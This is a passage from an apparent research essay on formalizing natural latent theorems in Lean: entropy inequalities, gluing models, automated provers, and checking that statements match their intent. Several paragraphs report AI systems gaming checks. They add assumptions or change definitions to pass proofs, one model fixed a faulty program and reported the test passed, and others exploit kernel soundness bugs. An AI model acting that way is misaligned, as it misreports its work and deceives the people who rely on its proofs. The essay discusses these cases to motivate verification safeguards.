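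In the library's notation, "Mediator Determines Redund" for two observables is a single inequality:

```lean
theorem mediator_determines_redund :
    H[Λ' | Λ ; μ] ≤ I[X₁ : X₂ | Λ ; μ] + H[Λ' | X₁ ; μ] + H[Λ' | X₂ ; μ]
```

The full statement would also have hypotheses that all four variables are measurable and have finite range. This is a Shannon-type inequality, which means that it follows from the non-negativity of conditional mutual information. The earlier proof on paper translates step by step:

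1. `cond_chain_rule` splits H(Λ'|Λ) into I(X1;Λ'|Λ) and H(Λ'|Λ,X1).
2. `entropy_submodular` bounds H(Λ'|Λ,X1) by H(Λ'|X1).
3. `condMutual_comp_comp_le`, applied to the function that drops X2 from the pair (X2,Λ'), bounds I(X1;Λ'|Λ) by I(X1;X2,Λ'|Λ).
4. `cond_chain_rule` splits this bound into I(X1;X2|Λ) and I(X1;Λ'|Λ,X2).
5. I(X1;Λ'|Λ,X2) is at most H(Λ'|Λ,X2), because entropy is non-negative, and `entropy_submodular` bounds this by H(Λ'|X2).

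A shorter proof uses the four terms that make up the gap between the two sides: I(Λ;Λ'|X1), I(Λ;Λ'|X2), I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') and H(Λ'|Λ,X1,X2). The three mutual informations are non-negative by `condMutualInfo_nonneg`, and the conditional entropy is non-negative too. If we use the chain rule to write every quantity in terms of joint entropies, Mathlib's `linarith` tactic, which derives linear inequalities from others, can finish the proof.

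Matching expressions is the tedious part. Lean treats the entropies of ⟨X, ⟨Y, Z⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨Y, X⟩, Z⟩ as different expressions until someone proves them equal. Four variables can be ordered and bracketed in 120 ways, all with the same joint entropy. The library's relabelling lemmas prove these equalities, but a proof still has to apply them wherever the expressions differ.

The theorem for noisy latents is just as accessible. The right side of its inequality minus the left side, plus 2·I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2), is exactly

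I(Λ;Λ'|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ').

The noisy theorem assumes that I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2) is zero, so three uses of `condMutualInfo_nonneg` prove it.

Two further results need a little work. The first is that Λ' is a function of Λ when all the errors are zero. The library proves that a variable with zero entropy is constant with probability 1, and we would have to apply this for each value of Λ and assemble the constants into a function. The second is the theorem for any number of observables, whose proof needs induction and a chain rule for a list of variables. The theorem above already covers many observables grouped into two batches, because each batch is itself a random variable.

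### Gluing two models together

The inequality assumes that Λ and Λ' are functions on the same sample space, but in Theorem 2 they come from different models. Alice's model is a distribution over (X1,X2,ΛA) and Bob's is one over (X1,X2,ΛB). In Lean these would normally be two measures on two spaces, so an expression like H(ΛA|ΛB) has no meaning until we construct a third space on which both latents are defined.

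The natural construction glues the models together along the observables. Draw x1 and x2 from the distribution that the agents share, then draw each latent separately from its own model:

P[x1,x2] · PA[λA|x1,x2] · PB[λB|x1,x2].

Summing out λB gives back Alice's model, and summing out λA gives back Bob's. Each agent's errors then carry over to the new space by the library's lemmas on identically distributed variables. The latents are also independent given the observables, the extra assumption the noisy theorem requires. The agents may disagree about anything else, since Wentworth and Lorell allow each agent's full model to contain other observables.

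The library's conditionally independent copies are almost what we need, but they are two draws of the same variable from the same model, and here the draws come from different models. We can still get the glued distribution from the existing lemma. We toss a fair coin to choose a model, and let Λ be that model's latent, labelled "Alice" or "Bob". The observables carry no information about the coin because the agents agree on their distribution. We then take two conditionally independent copies of Λ given the observables, and keep only the cases where the first is labelled "Alice" and the second "Bob". This happens with probability one quarter whatever the observables are, so the selection doesn't change their distribution, and the result is the glued distribution.

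It would be simpler to generalize the lemma or to build the distribution from two Markov kernels. Mathlib has an extensive theory of these kernels, described in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025).

We could avoid the construction by stating the theorem for every joint distribution that fits both models. But if no such distribution existed, the theorem would be vacuously true, so we would still have to prove that one exists. The construction is unnecessary when Alice's latent is a function of the observables, ΛA = f(X1,X2), because f(X1,X2) is already a variable in Bob's model. The deterministic latent Γ of the 2026 theorem has this form, so we can use it in Bob's model directly.

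Gluing requires the agents' distributions over the observables to agree exactly. If they differ even slightly, no joint distribution with a single pair (X1,X2) can reproduce both models.

The necessity half of Theorem 2 is easy to prove because the proof only needs the cases where Bob uses X1 or X2 as his latent. But the statement covers every latent Bob might use. Lean has no type of all types, so the statement has to specify a universe (a level in Lean's hierarchy of types) that contains the possible sets of values for Bob's latent. That universe must also contain the sets of values of X1 and X2, or the proof cannot use X1 or X2 as Bob's latent.

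### Diagrams

The two basic theorems don't need Bayes nets, but a formal version of Wentworth and Lorell's general rules does. The library has no definition of what it means for a distribution to factor over a graph. Their definition uses the KL divergence from P to a product of conditional probabilities. Expanding the logarithm turns this into a difference of entropies:

error = Σ H(Xi | parents of Xi) − H(X1,...,Xn).

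For the mediation diagram, this is H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) − H(Λ,X1,X2), which equals I(X1;X2|Λ). The library can express the formula without divergences or product distributions. A sketch of the definition in Lean is:

```lean
noncomputable def diagramError (X : ∀ i, Ω → S i) (parents : ι → Finset ι) : ℝ :=
  (∑ i, H[X i | fun ω (j : parents i) ↦ X j ω ; μ]) - H[fun ω i ↦ X i ω ; μ]
```

It would need a condition that the graph has no cycles. Otherwise the "error" could be negative. For example, if X1 and X2 are copies of one fair coin toss and each is the other's parent, both conditional entropies are zero and the "error" is −1 bit.

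With this definition, the dangly bit lemma takes a few lines to prove. Attaching another copy of Y to X adds H(Y|X) to the sum and H(Y|everything else) to the joint entropy, so the error grows by the difference, which is at most H(Y|X). The proof of the Frankenstein rule needs the chain rule for n variables, which turns the error into a sum of non-negative terms, one for each variable. In both proofs, the groups of variables are the sets of parents, and they raise the same typing problem that delayed the PFR project.

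The bookkeeping rule and factorization transfer compare P with another distribution Q, so they need a KL divergence. In the bookkeeping rule, Q is a product of P's conditional probabilities, so it is positive wherever P is. The divergence is therefore finite on a finite table, and the PFR project's real-valued version is enough. In factorization transfer, Q can be any distribution that fits the diagram, so a theorem stated with real-valued divergences needs a hypothesis that the divergence is finite.

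### Continuous latents

The library's definitions return default values for continuous variables (see the previous section). Lean gives no warning because the signature of entropy accepts a variable with values in any measurable space, although the documentation of the PFR project's *PFR.ForMathlib.Entropy.Basic* describes the space as finite.

Take two batches of 1,000 tosses, recorded as sequences of heads and tails, with Λ the exact bias and a uniform prior. After conversion to bits, the library's definitions give:

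| Error | True value | Library's value |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error of Λ | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of Λ given X1 | Infinite | 0 |
| What X2 adds about Λ given X1 | About 0.5 | About 722 |

The library would give the zeros in the first two rows for any continuous latent, even one unrelated to the coin, so the first zero is correct only by accident. For the third row, the library applies the formula H[Λ] + H[X2] − H[⟨Λ, X2⟩] after conditioning on X1. Both entropies that involve Λ default to zero, which leaves the full entropy of the second batch given the first.

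Any continuous variable would therefore count as a perfect natural latent under the deterministic definition. The library's theorems assume finite ranges, which prevents anyone from deriving a false conclusion this way. A definition of "natural latent" built on the same functions would need its own hypothesis.

The easiest remedy is to make the latent finite. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem*, the post that offered the reward for the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem, describes a collection of coins labelled 00000 to 11111, whose probability of heads rises in equal steps from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it 200 times, then 200 times more. The two batches are independent given the label because the label fixes the bias exactly, and the library's definitions all have their usual meaning because the label has only 32 values. For a nearly fair coin, one batch leaves a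 little over 2 bits of uncertainty about the label, so this is still an example of a noisy latent. Adding digits to the label brings the model as close to the continuous one as we like.

We can also keep the continuous latent if we measure only the entropy of the observables. For each value of the bias, the observables have an ordinary finite distribution. Its entropy, averaged over the bias, is a sound definition of H(X1,X2|Λ). The three stochastic errors need nothing more, because

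I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) − H(X1,X2|Λ),

I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(X2|X1) − H(X1,X2|Λ) + H(X1|Λ),

and the third error is the same with X1 and X2 exchanged. The PFR library's entropy of a Markov kernel is exactly this kind of average. Mathlib can supply the kernel, since it has conditional distributions that don't require conditioning on an event of probability zero. Someone would have to check which of the library's lemmas about kernels still hold for a continuous Λ and reprove the others. The deterministic error H(Λ|X1) really is infinite for the bias, so no version with real values can express it.

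Exact results can be proved without entropy. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, and that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. For any set B of values, let p be the probability, given Λ, that f1(X1) is in B. By independence, the probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) are both in B is p². Since the two values are equal, this probability is also p. Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Λ therefore determines whether the redund is in B. This is the exact form of Theorem 1, and it allows continuous variables of any ordinary kind.

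*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026), a machine-learning paper, took a similar route. It includes a Lean version of its main theorem, translated with generative AI. The variables take values in standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets, the real numbers and most other spaces used in probability. The written proof deduces conditional independence from maximizing a mutual information, but the Lean version assumes the conditional independence and doesn't formalize the mutual information or the optimization problem. This simplification is reasonable for an exact theorem, but it gives no error bounds.

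### The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem

The 2026 theorem can be stated using the PFR library, since both sides are sums of the library's basic quantities. A best deterministic latent exists because there are only finitely many to choose from.

For noisy latents, existence is harder to prove because a latent can have any number of values. For a fixed table, its total stochastic error is

H(X1|X2) + H(X2|X1) + Σ P[λ]·(2H(X1|λ) + 2H(X2|λ) − 3H(X1,X2|λ)),

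where H(X1|λ) is the entropy of X1 when Λ = λ. Apart from a constant, the error is therefore an average over the values of Λ. Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets then says that a latent with at most one more value than the table has cells can match the error of any other. These latents form a closed and bounded set, and the error is continuous on it, so a minimum exists. Mathlib has Carathéodory's theorem, and the PFR project already uses compactness in the same way to find the minimum of τ. This part would be extra work but not new territory.

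The code published with *Redux*, Lorell's announcement of the 2026 proof, already proves that the minimum exists. The main theorem doesn't need this, because it applies to every Λ, whether or not a best one exists.

The hard part is showing that the minimum over functions is at most a constant times the minimum over noisy latents. The proof with the constant 698 uses maximal correlation, a bilinear form and Hölder's inequality. Mathlib has Hölder's inequality, but the PFR library was built to compare entropies of sums in a group and has no theory of maximal correlation. The PFR library could supply the definitions and the entropy calculations at the start and end of the proof, but someone would have to write the steps in between.

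Once the theorem for two observables is available, the library becomes useful again, because the extension to n observables and the corollary that Bob's latent nearly determines Γ both take Γ as given and use only Shannon-type inequalities.

| Result | Fit with the PFR library | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 for two observables | Ready | Nothing but the proof itself |
| The same theorem for noisy latents | Ready | Nothing but the proof itself |
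| Theorem 1 for n observables | Needs extra work | A chain rule for n variables |
| Theorem 2 | Needs extra work | A lemma that glues two models together |
| Diagram rules | Needs extra work | A definition of factorization over a graph |
| Stochastic errors of continuous latents | Needs extra work | Lemmas on the entropy of finite observables given a continuous latent |
| Existence of a best stochastic latent | Needs extra work | A bound on the number of values |
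| Deterministic errors of continuous latents | Absent | A conditional entropy that can be infinite |
| Stochastic-to-deterministic theorem | Absent | Maximal correlation and the main argument |

### What existing projects use

*Redux* and the comments on it mention the analytic tools behind the improved constant but no entropy library. The check of the 698 proof ran 8,734 build jobs, which suggests that the project imports most or all of Mathlib, a library of thousands of files. The PFR project is small by comparison, so the job count doesn't show whether the proof uses PFR.

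Reservoir lists two packages that depend on PFR, and neither is a repository of natural latent proofs. This is weak evidence, because Reservoir does not index every Lean repository, and a project can copy definitions from PFR without depending on it.

The entry for the AI safety workbench, a repository called ai-safety-formalization-atlas, describes it in general terms as a place where researchers and AI agents can turn safety questions into machine-checked proofs. It doesn't mention natural latents. Reservoir's *tCSlib* lists 15 dependencies for the computer science library, including one fixed commit of Mathlib. Anyone building on both packages would first have to bring them to the same version of PFR.

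In 2025, Srinivas asked whether to depend on PFR or to copy the relevant definitions and credit them in a comment. He needed only basic facts about entropy on a finite set, such as concavity. For the basic natural latent theorems, copying looks easier, because they use four definitions and a short list of lemmas, while a project that depends on PFR has to keep matching its Lean and Mathlib versions. The case for depending on PFR is stronger if a project also needs conditionally independent copies or entropy for kernels, which take much more code to reproduce.

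Borrowing and private definitions also create extra work. In the one reported case, a reader of *Redux* had independently written a formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's announcement. The reader's definitions differed from Lorell's, so deriving one version from the other took some additional code, which the reader described as a small amount.

### Finite sums and Mathlib's divergence

Since the 2026 theorem covers only finite observables, a project can avoid measure theory and define entropy by finite sums. Atlas, a different project from the safety workbench, does this for a course on probabilistic methods in combinatorics. It defines the entropy of a probability mass function p on a finite type as the sum of −p(s)·log p(s), and conditional entropy as a similar double sum over a table for two variables. This approach requires no measurability proofs, but it excludes continuous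 latents and needs a separate marginal table for every new combination of variables. The PFR library treats all variables as functions on one space, so it can combine them freely.

Another option is to use Mathlib's klDiv without PFR. It works for continuous variables and can be infinite, so it would also cover the deterministic error of an exact bias. Its values are awkward to subtract, but that matters less for natural latents than for additive combinatorics, because Wentworth and Lorell's diagrammatic proofs only add errors.

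Such a proof would use the data processing inequality to drop variables from a diagram. Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, gives its general form as

D(κ∘μ, κ∘ν) ≤ D(μ,ν),

where κ is any way of processing data, possibly with added noise. Processing the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Luccioli worked on this in a project led by Degenne, and *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* reports that results on divergences from that work are being moved into Mathlib. For a library meant to last, this seems a better foundation than PFR. For proving Theorem 1 this week, PFR is more convenient because its lemmas are already about entropy.

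### Isabelle and Rocq

Other proof assistants had information theory earlier. Hölzl and Heller developed it for Isabelle in *Theory Information*, using a probability library based on general measures. It defines KL divergence from the logarithm of the Radon–Nikodym derivative, which is the ratio of two probability densities when they exist and is also defined for many distributions without densities. The definition therefore covers continuous latents. The base of the logarithm is a parameter, so results can be in bits. However, the definition converts the derivative to an ordinary real number, turning infinity into zero, so users have to watch for default values here too.

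Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has an information theory library called infotheo. Project Awesome's *Infotheo* lists the papers behind it, which include work on error-correcting codes and on reasoning about conditional probabilities and joint distributions, and the latter is close to what the natural latent theorems need. Infotheo and Isabelle would both deserve serious consideration if the field were starting from nothing, but the stochastic-to-deterministic proofs are in Lean, and Rocq and Isabelle cannot simply import them. The basic theorems are so short that having a better library for them would not make up for redoing the long stochastic-to-deterministic proofs.

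### Automatic provers

For Shannon-type inequalities, a computer can find the proof as well as check it. With n variables, there are 2^n − 1 joint entropies, one for each non-empty group. Every Shannon-type inequality follows from a finite list of elemental ones, which state that

H(Xi | all the other variables) ≥ 0 and I(Xi;Xj | any group of the others) ≥ 0.

The four variables in Theorem 1 have 15 joint entropies, which satisfy 28 elemental inequalities. A linear program can test a proposed inequality by minimizing its right side minus its left side over all sets of 15 numbers that satisfy the 28 inequalities. If the minimum is zero, the proposed inequality is Shannon-type.

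The same calculation produces a proof. *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities* (2017) uses the dual solution of the linear program, which gives each elemental inequality a non-negative weight. The weighted sum equals the difference between the two sides of the inequality being proved, so the difference cannot be negative. For Theorem 1, it is enough to give weight 1 to the four terms of the shorter Lean proof and weight 0 to the other 24 inequalities. Assumptions such as conditional independence enter the program as equations with their own weights. In the noisy version, the equation I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2) = 0 has weight 2.

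The best-known prover of this kind is ITIP, a MATLAB package. *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (2024) describes some of its successors. Xitip replaces MATLAB with a solver written in C. AITIP runs in the cloud and writes out its proofs. When an inequality isn't Shannon-type, it gives hints for constructing a smallest counterexample. The paper's own method first simplifies the problem by elimination and avoids linear programming, which can introduce numerical errors. *Proving Information Inequalities and Identities with Symbolic Computation* (2022) presents a method that also produces proofs free of such errors.

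Numerical errors matter less if Lean checks the result, because a proof that uses wrong weights from an outside program won't compile. `linarith` can also find the weights itself, using exact fractions, once it has the elemental inequalities as hypotheses. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) instead uses language models to guide a tree search. For an inequality with four or five variables, linear programming seems hard to improve on, because it needs no training and its answer is conclusive.

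These methods need much more computation as the number of variables grows. Ten variables have 11,530 elemental inequalities, and 20 have about 50 million. Each run covers only one value of n, so repeated runs cannot prove a theorem for every number of observables. The methods are most useful for testing such a theorem at small n before someone attempts the induction.

They also cannot construct a new variable. *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (2021) extends the method to existential information inequalities, which hold for some choice of auxiliary variable. The framework includes the copy lemma, which adds a conditionally independent copy of a variable and can be used to prove non-Shannon-type inequalities. Gluing two models together is closely related to this lemma.

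The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem can also be stated in existential form, as the claim that for any X1, X2 and Λ there is a Γ with small enough errors. To prove it this way, a program would need a rule for constructing Γ from the variables it has. Exact copies and common parts don't provide one, because a little noise destroys the common part. Lorell is still looking for a constructive proof.

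## How can one tell that a Lean theorem says what was meant?

Lean can check a proof that nobody has read carefully, as it did with Lorell's. But its kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check whether that statement matches what its author meant (statement fidelity).

### The links between a proof and a claim

Someone who relies on a Lean theorem relies on five things:

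| Link | What can go wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | Independently written kernels |
| Axioms | The proof uses an unproved assumption | "#print axioms" or comparator |
| Definitions | "Redundancy error" is the wrong quantity | People, helped by test lemmas |
| Top-level statement | It has an extra hypothesis, or its quantifiers are in the wrong order | People, then comparator once they have written a target |
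| Informal claim | The formal theorem is true but differs from the one in the text | People |

Software can do most of the checking for the first two links, but only if someone runs the right tools. The Lean editor puts a double blue tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if a lemma used in the proof contains "sorry". A tactic can also bypass the kernel and add an unchecked theorem to Lean's internal state. A tool called lean4checker guards against this by replaying the compiled proofs through the kernel. Proofs that depend on heavy calculation need another check, because they may call compiled code whose results the kernel accepts without checking. Each such calculation now appears as an extra axiom in the output of "#print axioms".

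Niels Voss listed past failures in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started. One failure was that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a tactic that searches for a suitable lemma found nothing, Lean sometimes filled the gap with "sorry" and gave no warning. Printing the axioms would have exposed the "sorry".

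### What comparator compares

Comparator automates part of the checking of theorem statements by comparing a solution with a target file that has "sorry" in place of the proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool compares the theorem and every definition its statement depends on, and rejects any axiom outside a permitted list. A solver therefore cannot change the definition of "redundancy error" while keeping the name.

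The user has to trust everything the target file imports. The user also must not have compiled the solution earlier outside comparator's isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, which could rewrite the target. Comparator doesn't check whether the target states the intended theorem. If the target uses the wrong definition of redundancy, comparator will approve a proof of the wrong theorem.

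A target may also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, which weakens the guarantee. The example from Lean asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope of getting "true" or "false". A solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The same trick would work on a target that asked for the best constant in the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem. The solver could define C as the smallest constant that works and use Lorell's theorem to show that one exists. This answer would be correct but wouldn't show whether C is 2 or 6, so a person has to read whatever goes in the blank.

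### A second formal statement of the same conjecture

The best evidence that the natural latents theorem says what was meant comes from a commenter who had independently formalized the same conjecture, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. A short piece of glue code derived the commenter's version from Lorell's theorem, and the commenter then ran comparator on the result.

A reader can accept the commenter's theorem without trusting Lorell's definitions or any AI output. If Lorell had defined mediation wrongly, the glue code would have failed to compile unless the mistake made no difference to the commenter's version. The commenter's statement and its definitions still have to be checked by eye, but they are far shorter than the proof. Having two versions also makes a misreading of the conjecture easier to catch, because it would go unnoticed only if it occurred in both, in compatible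 forms.

The glue code shows only that Lorell's theorem implies the commenter's, not that the two are equivalent. Both versions are based on the same posts, so an ambiguity there could have misled both authors. The check covers only the theorem as Lorell first announced it, so each improved constant or extension to more observables needs its own target.

A project can set up this arrangement from the start. In lean-eval, a set of benchmark problems from Lean, a trusted file contains the statement and the solver writes the proof in separate files. A fixed bridge file connects the two for comparator, much like the commenter's glue code.

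### Two slips that the kernel could not catch

Two later mistakes in the natural latent proofs got past the kernel, because every theorem involved was true.

In the first, satchlj proved a bound for weak redundancy when he had meant ordinary redundancy. He had looked over the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them. The mistake is easy to make because the two conditions are the same for two observables.

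The two redundancy conditions differ when there are three observables. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, let X3 record whether they match, and let Λ be the pair (X1, X2). Any two observables determine Λ, so its weak redundancy errors are all zero, but each observable alone leaves one bit of Λ unknown. The theorem for weak redundancy applies to more latents but guarantees less about the resulting deterministic latent, so it can't replace the theorem satchlj wanted. Comparator would have caught the mistake only if someone had written a target with the right condition, and satchlj would probably have written the same wrong condition in both files.

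The other mistake was the mismatched constant. The announced constant was 698, but the theorems that other projects would import still used 1771. Their bound was valid but about two and a half times looser than the announced one. Comparator would have caught this if the target had stated the exported theorems with 698.

### What an audit by a language model adds

Claude Opus 5 found the mismatched constant while checking the proof of 698. Another reader had a team of Sol and Opus agents look for exploits in Lorell's original proof and compare its statement with the intended theorem. They reported that it was fine.

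A model's report of a mismatch is worth much more than its report that nothing is wrong, because anyone can open the file and check the mismatch. A clean audit gives us nothing specific to check, so we have to trust the model's reading of the definitions. The auditing models may also share blind spots with the models that wrote the proof. One reader suggested that a model could fall into the same frame of mind as the AI-written text it was reading, even if that included cheating and hiding it. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to count several clean audits as independent evidence.

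Models can also introduce the errors that an audit should catch. The commenter with the independent formalization had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier. An applicant for funding on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change definitions for the same reason. Outside Lean, proof engineers gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it passed. These anecdotes don't establish how often models behave this way, but they are reason enough to have a person read the statement whenever the same model writes both the statement and the proof.

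An audit is more useful if the model has to produce something we can check, such as a Lean proof that two definitions agree or a numerical case where they differ. For example, readers could check the arithmetic in Opus 5's counterexample to the version of the theorem with separate error bounds.

In the Manifund proposal, a person writes the definitions, the theorem statement and some test lemmas without AI assistance, and AI systems write most of the proofs. Comparator then checks that the proofs match the human-written statements. According to the proposal, this works best when statements are short compared with their proofs, which is true of the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem.

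### Deliberate exploits and kernel bugs

Changing a definition takes no special knowledge of Lean's internals. A system rewarded for getting proofs accepted could also look for flaws in the checker. For this reason, some proof engineers argue that interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and it can redefine notation so that a familiar symbol means something else. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had recorded 83 reports of proofs of "False", nine of them still open. A commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses reflected a lack of effort, not a fundamental difficulty, and that its kernel had no known holes, but the claim about the kernel is no longer true.

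The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 relied on a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean allows data types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To handle these, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. According to the postmortem excerpts that skybrian posted, a parameter disappeared from this auxiliary type if no constructor field mentioned it. The kernel then never checked that parameter, so it could contain an invalid expression. In ordinary Lean code, an earlier stage of processing catches the expression, but a program can bypass that stage by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

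The external checker nanoda did inspect the parameter, so the proof also had to exploit the unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, although he couldn't rule out that his model had seen the report of that bug. The checker lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because that part of its code was ported from the kernel, so running it as a second check would have added no protection against this flaw.

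In their notes on the fix, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports fixes for three soundness issues found by adversarial AI testing, which may include the July bugs. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a bug in which hash collisions (different expressions with the same short numerical fingerprint) led to a proof of "False". Version 4.33.0 of the official kernel still accepted that proof, even when replaying it from exported data, but kernels that independently construct the relevant rule rejected it.

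*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether AI models will learn to cheat by exploiting such bugs. The bettor who thinks they will argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Lean's guide to validating proofs now lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for its strictest checks. An older edition listed only proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions.

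For the natural latent theorems, a kernel exploit seems much less likely than a mistake in a statement. Both known mistakes were in statements, and nobody has reported an exploit in these proofs. Protecting against the known kernel bugs only requires running comparator again with current versions of Lean and nanoda.

### Standards for proofs of open problems

Rute wanted the Lean community to publish clear guidance and standard target files for open problems that import only Mathlib. He would not forbid extra axioms, but thought each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Joseph Myers added that Mathlib would first need more of the definitions these problems use, with enough lemmas about each definition to show that it is correct.

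In the same discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that checking a proof of a famous conjecture is easier than checking that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a preprint. Many people have scrutinized the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. An average referee would struggle to tell whether the formal and informal versions of an unfamiliar lemma are the same, even with a cooperative author.

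The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem is closer to the preprint lemma. Its terms come from a small research programme whose definitions have changed over time. Mathlib has no Shannon entropy, so a target that imports only Mathlib must define that too, which makes the target longer and gives readers more to check.

Chow also recommended stating explicitly who the adversary is. A government promoting its own cryptography calls for different precautions than a person who won't admit a mistake, or an AI model that has no malicious intent but is good at persuading people and exploiting subtle bugs. That kind of model is the realistic concern for the natural latent proofs.

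### Checks for a natural latent statement

The definitions are the place to start. Suppose that a file defines `detError` and `stochError` as the total deterministic and stochastic errors of a latent over two observables. In the PFR library's notation, and leaving out the routine hypotheses, some useful test lemmas are:

```lean
-- A constant latent has only a mediation error.
example : detError X₁ X₂ (fun _ ↦ ()) μ = I[X₁ : X₂ ; μ] := by sorry

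-- A copy of X₁ has only the redundancy error for X₂.
example : detError X₁ X₂ X₁ μ = H[X₁ | X₂ ; μ] := by sorry

-- Noise N, independent of everything else, leaves the stochastic total unchanged.
example : stochError X₁ X₂ ⟨Λ, N⟩ μ = stochError X₁ X₂ Λ μ := by sorry

-- The same noise raises both deterministic redundancy errors.
example : detError X₁ X₂ ⟨Λ, N⟩ μ = detError X₁ X₂ Λ μ + 2 * H[N ; μ] := by sorry
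```

Each "sorry" stands for a short proof. The first lemma would be false if H(Λ|X1) were mistakenly written as H(X1|Λ), since a constant latent gives no information about X1. The third would be false if `stochError` used the deterministic redundancy errors. With more than two observables, an example that distinguishes ordinary from weak redundancy is two coin tosses and a record of whether they match. A lemma stating that the redundancy error in this example is one bit for each observable can be proved for ordinary redundancy but is false for weak redundancy.

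Zero probabilities are the most important boundary case, because Lean defines division by zero as zero. Adding a value with probability zero to an observable should leave every error unchanged. The theorem should also require the latent to take finitely many values if it uses the PFR definitions, because their default values make any continuous latent look perfect.

The two-block table from the first section is a good known example. Its block label has no error of either kind, so the theorem should give a deterministic latent with zero total error. Applying the theorem to this table also tests the theorem's hypotheses. They would exclude the table if they required every cell to have positive probability, as the 2025 proof did. If they contradicted each other, the theorem would be vacuously true and would apply to no table.

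The order of the quantifiers needs a separate check. The intended theorem has one constant for all distributions:

there is a C such that, for every distribution, some Γ satisfies the bound for every Λ.

If "for every distribution" comes first, C can depend on the distribution, and the theorem becomes much easier even though its formal statement contains the same symbols. We can take C to be the smallest deterministic total divided by the smallest stochastic total. If the stochastic total is zero, this ratio is undefined, but the double Markov lemma then provides an exact deterministic latent. An infinite C, which Mathlib's extended numbers allow, would weaken the theorem similarly. Stating the theorem with an explicit number for C, such as 1771, avoids both problems. By contrast, exchanging the order of Γ and Λ changes nothing, since the best Γ works for every Λ.

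Lower bounds on C provide another test. The example of two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time shows that C must be at least 1.817. If a file accidentally defined the stochastic error as twice its true value, every proved upper bound on C would be half as large, which would look like progress. But the two bits would then give a lower bound of only about 0.91, so anyone who tried to prove 1.817 with the same definitions would fail and discover the mistake. If a file appears to prove the theorem with C = 1.5, either its statement is wrong or its proof relies on a bug in Lean.

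## What would machine-checked theorems buy alignment research, and what would they not?

A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem shows that the theorem is true, so other researchers can safely build on it. They would still need to find out whether the theorem applies to real minds and data, which much of the criticism of Wentworth's research has been about.

### Errors found in time

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell expected their 2025 proof to clear the way for a lot of later work, and they relied on it themselves within weeks. A year earlier, they had written a paper on natural latents for a conference, which they considered mediocre because it used stochastic latents and so all its guarantees came with an awkward caveat. They had accepted the caveat because they worried that deterministic latents would cover too few real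 cases. When they posted their September paper, which uses deterministic latents throughout, they explained that the new theorem seemed to remove this worry.

The proof failed when its key lemma turned out to be false, and for the next ten months nobody knew how much generality the new definition had lost.

A false lemma has no valid proof, so anyone trying to formalize this one would have got stuck at the Hellinger approximation. A missing step in a Lean proof is also harder to dismiss than the numerical counterexamples that Wentworth and Lorell had attributed to rounding error.

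It is unclear how often formalization would find such errors. The PFR contributors found only typos in the original paper, and one invalid step in a later extension. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library in which language models have fully formalized 11 papers on economics and computation, seven of them Garg's own. In one of his papers, a strict inequality turned out to need an unstated assumption that certain probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1. Much of the work on natural latents first appears in forum posts without formal review, so I expect errors to be more common there, but nobody has measured this.

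### Working with strangers and language models

The constant in the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem fell from 1771 to below 7 because people could use each other's proofs without refereeing them. The proof of the lowest figure combines its author's work with that of Lorell and two others. One contributor rebuilt another's code on his own computer, confirmed that it compiled, and then began improving the constant. Someone opened a prediction market on how low the constant would get by the end of September. Lean provides the easy way to decide whether a claimed proof counts that such a market needs.

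Language models make machine checking more valuable because they produce long arguments faster than anyone can read them. Without a checker, a mathematician who gets a hundred pages from a model has to look for errors by hand or ignore the result.

### Assumptions in plain view

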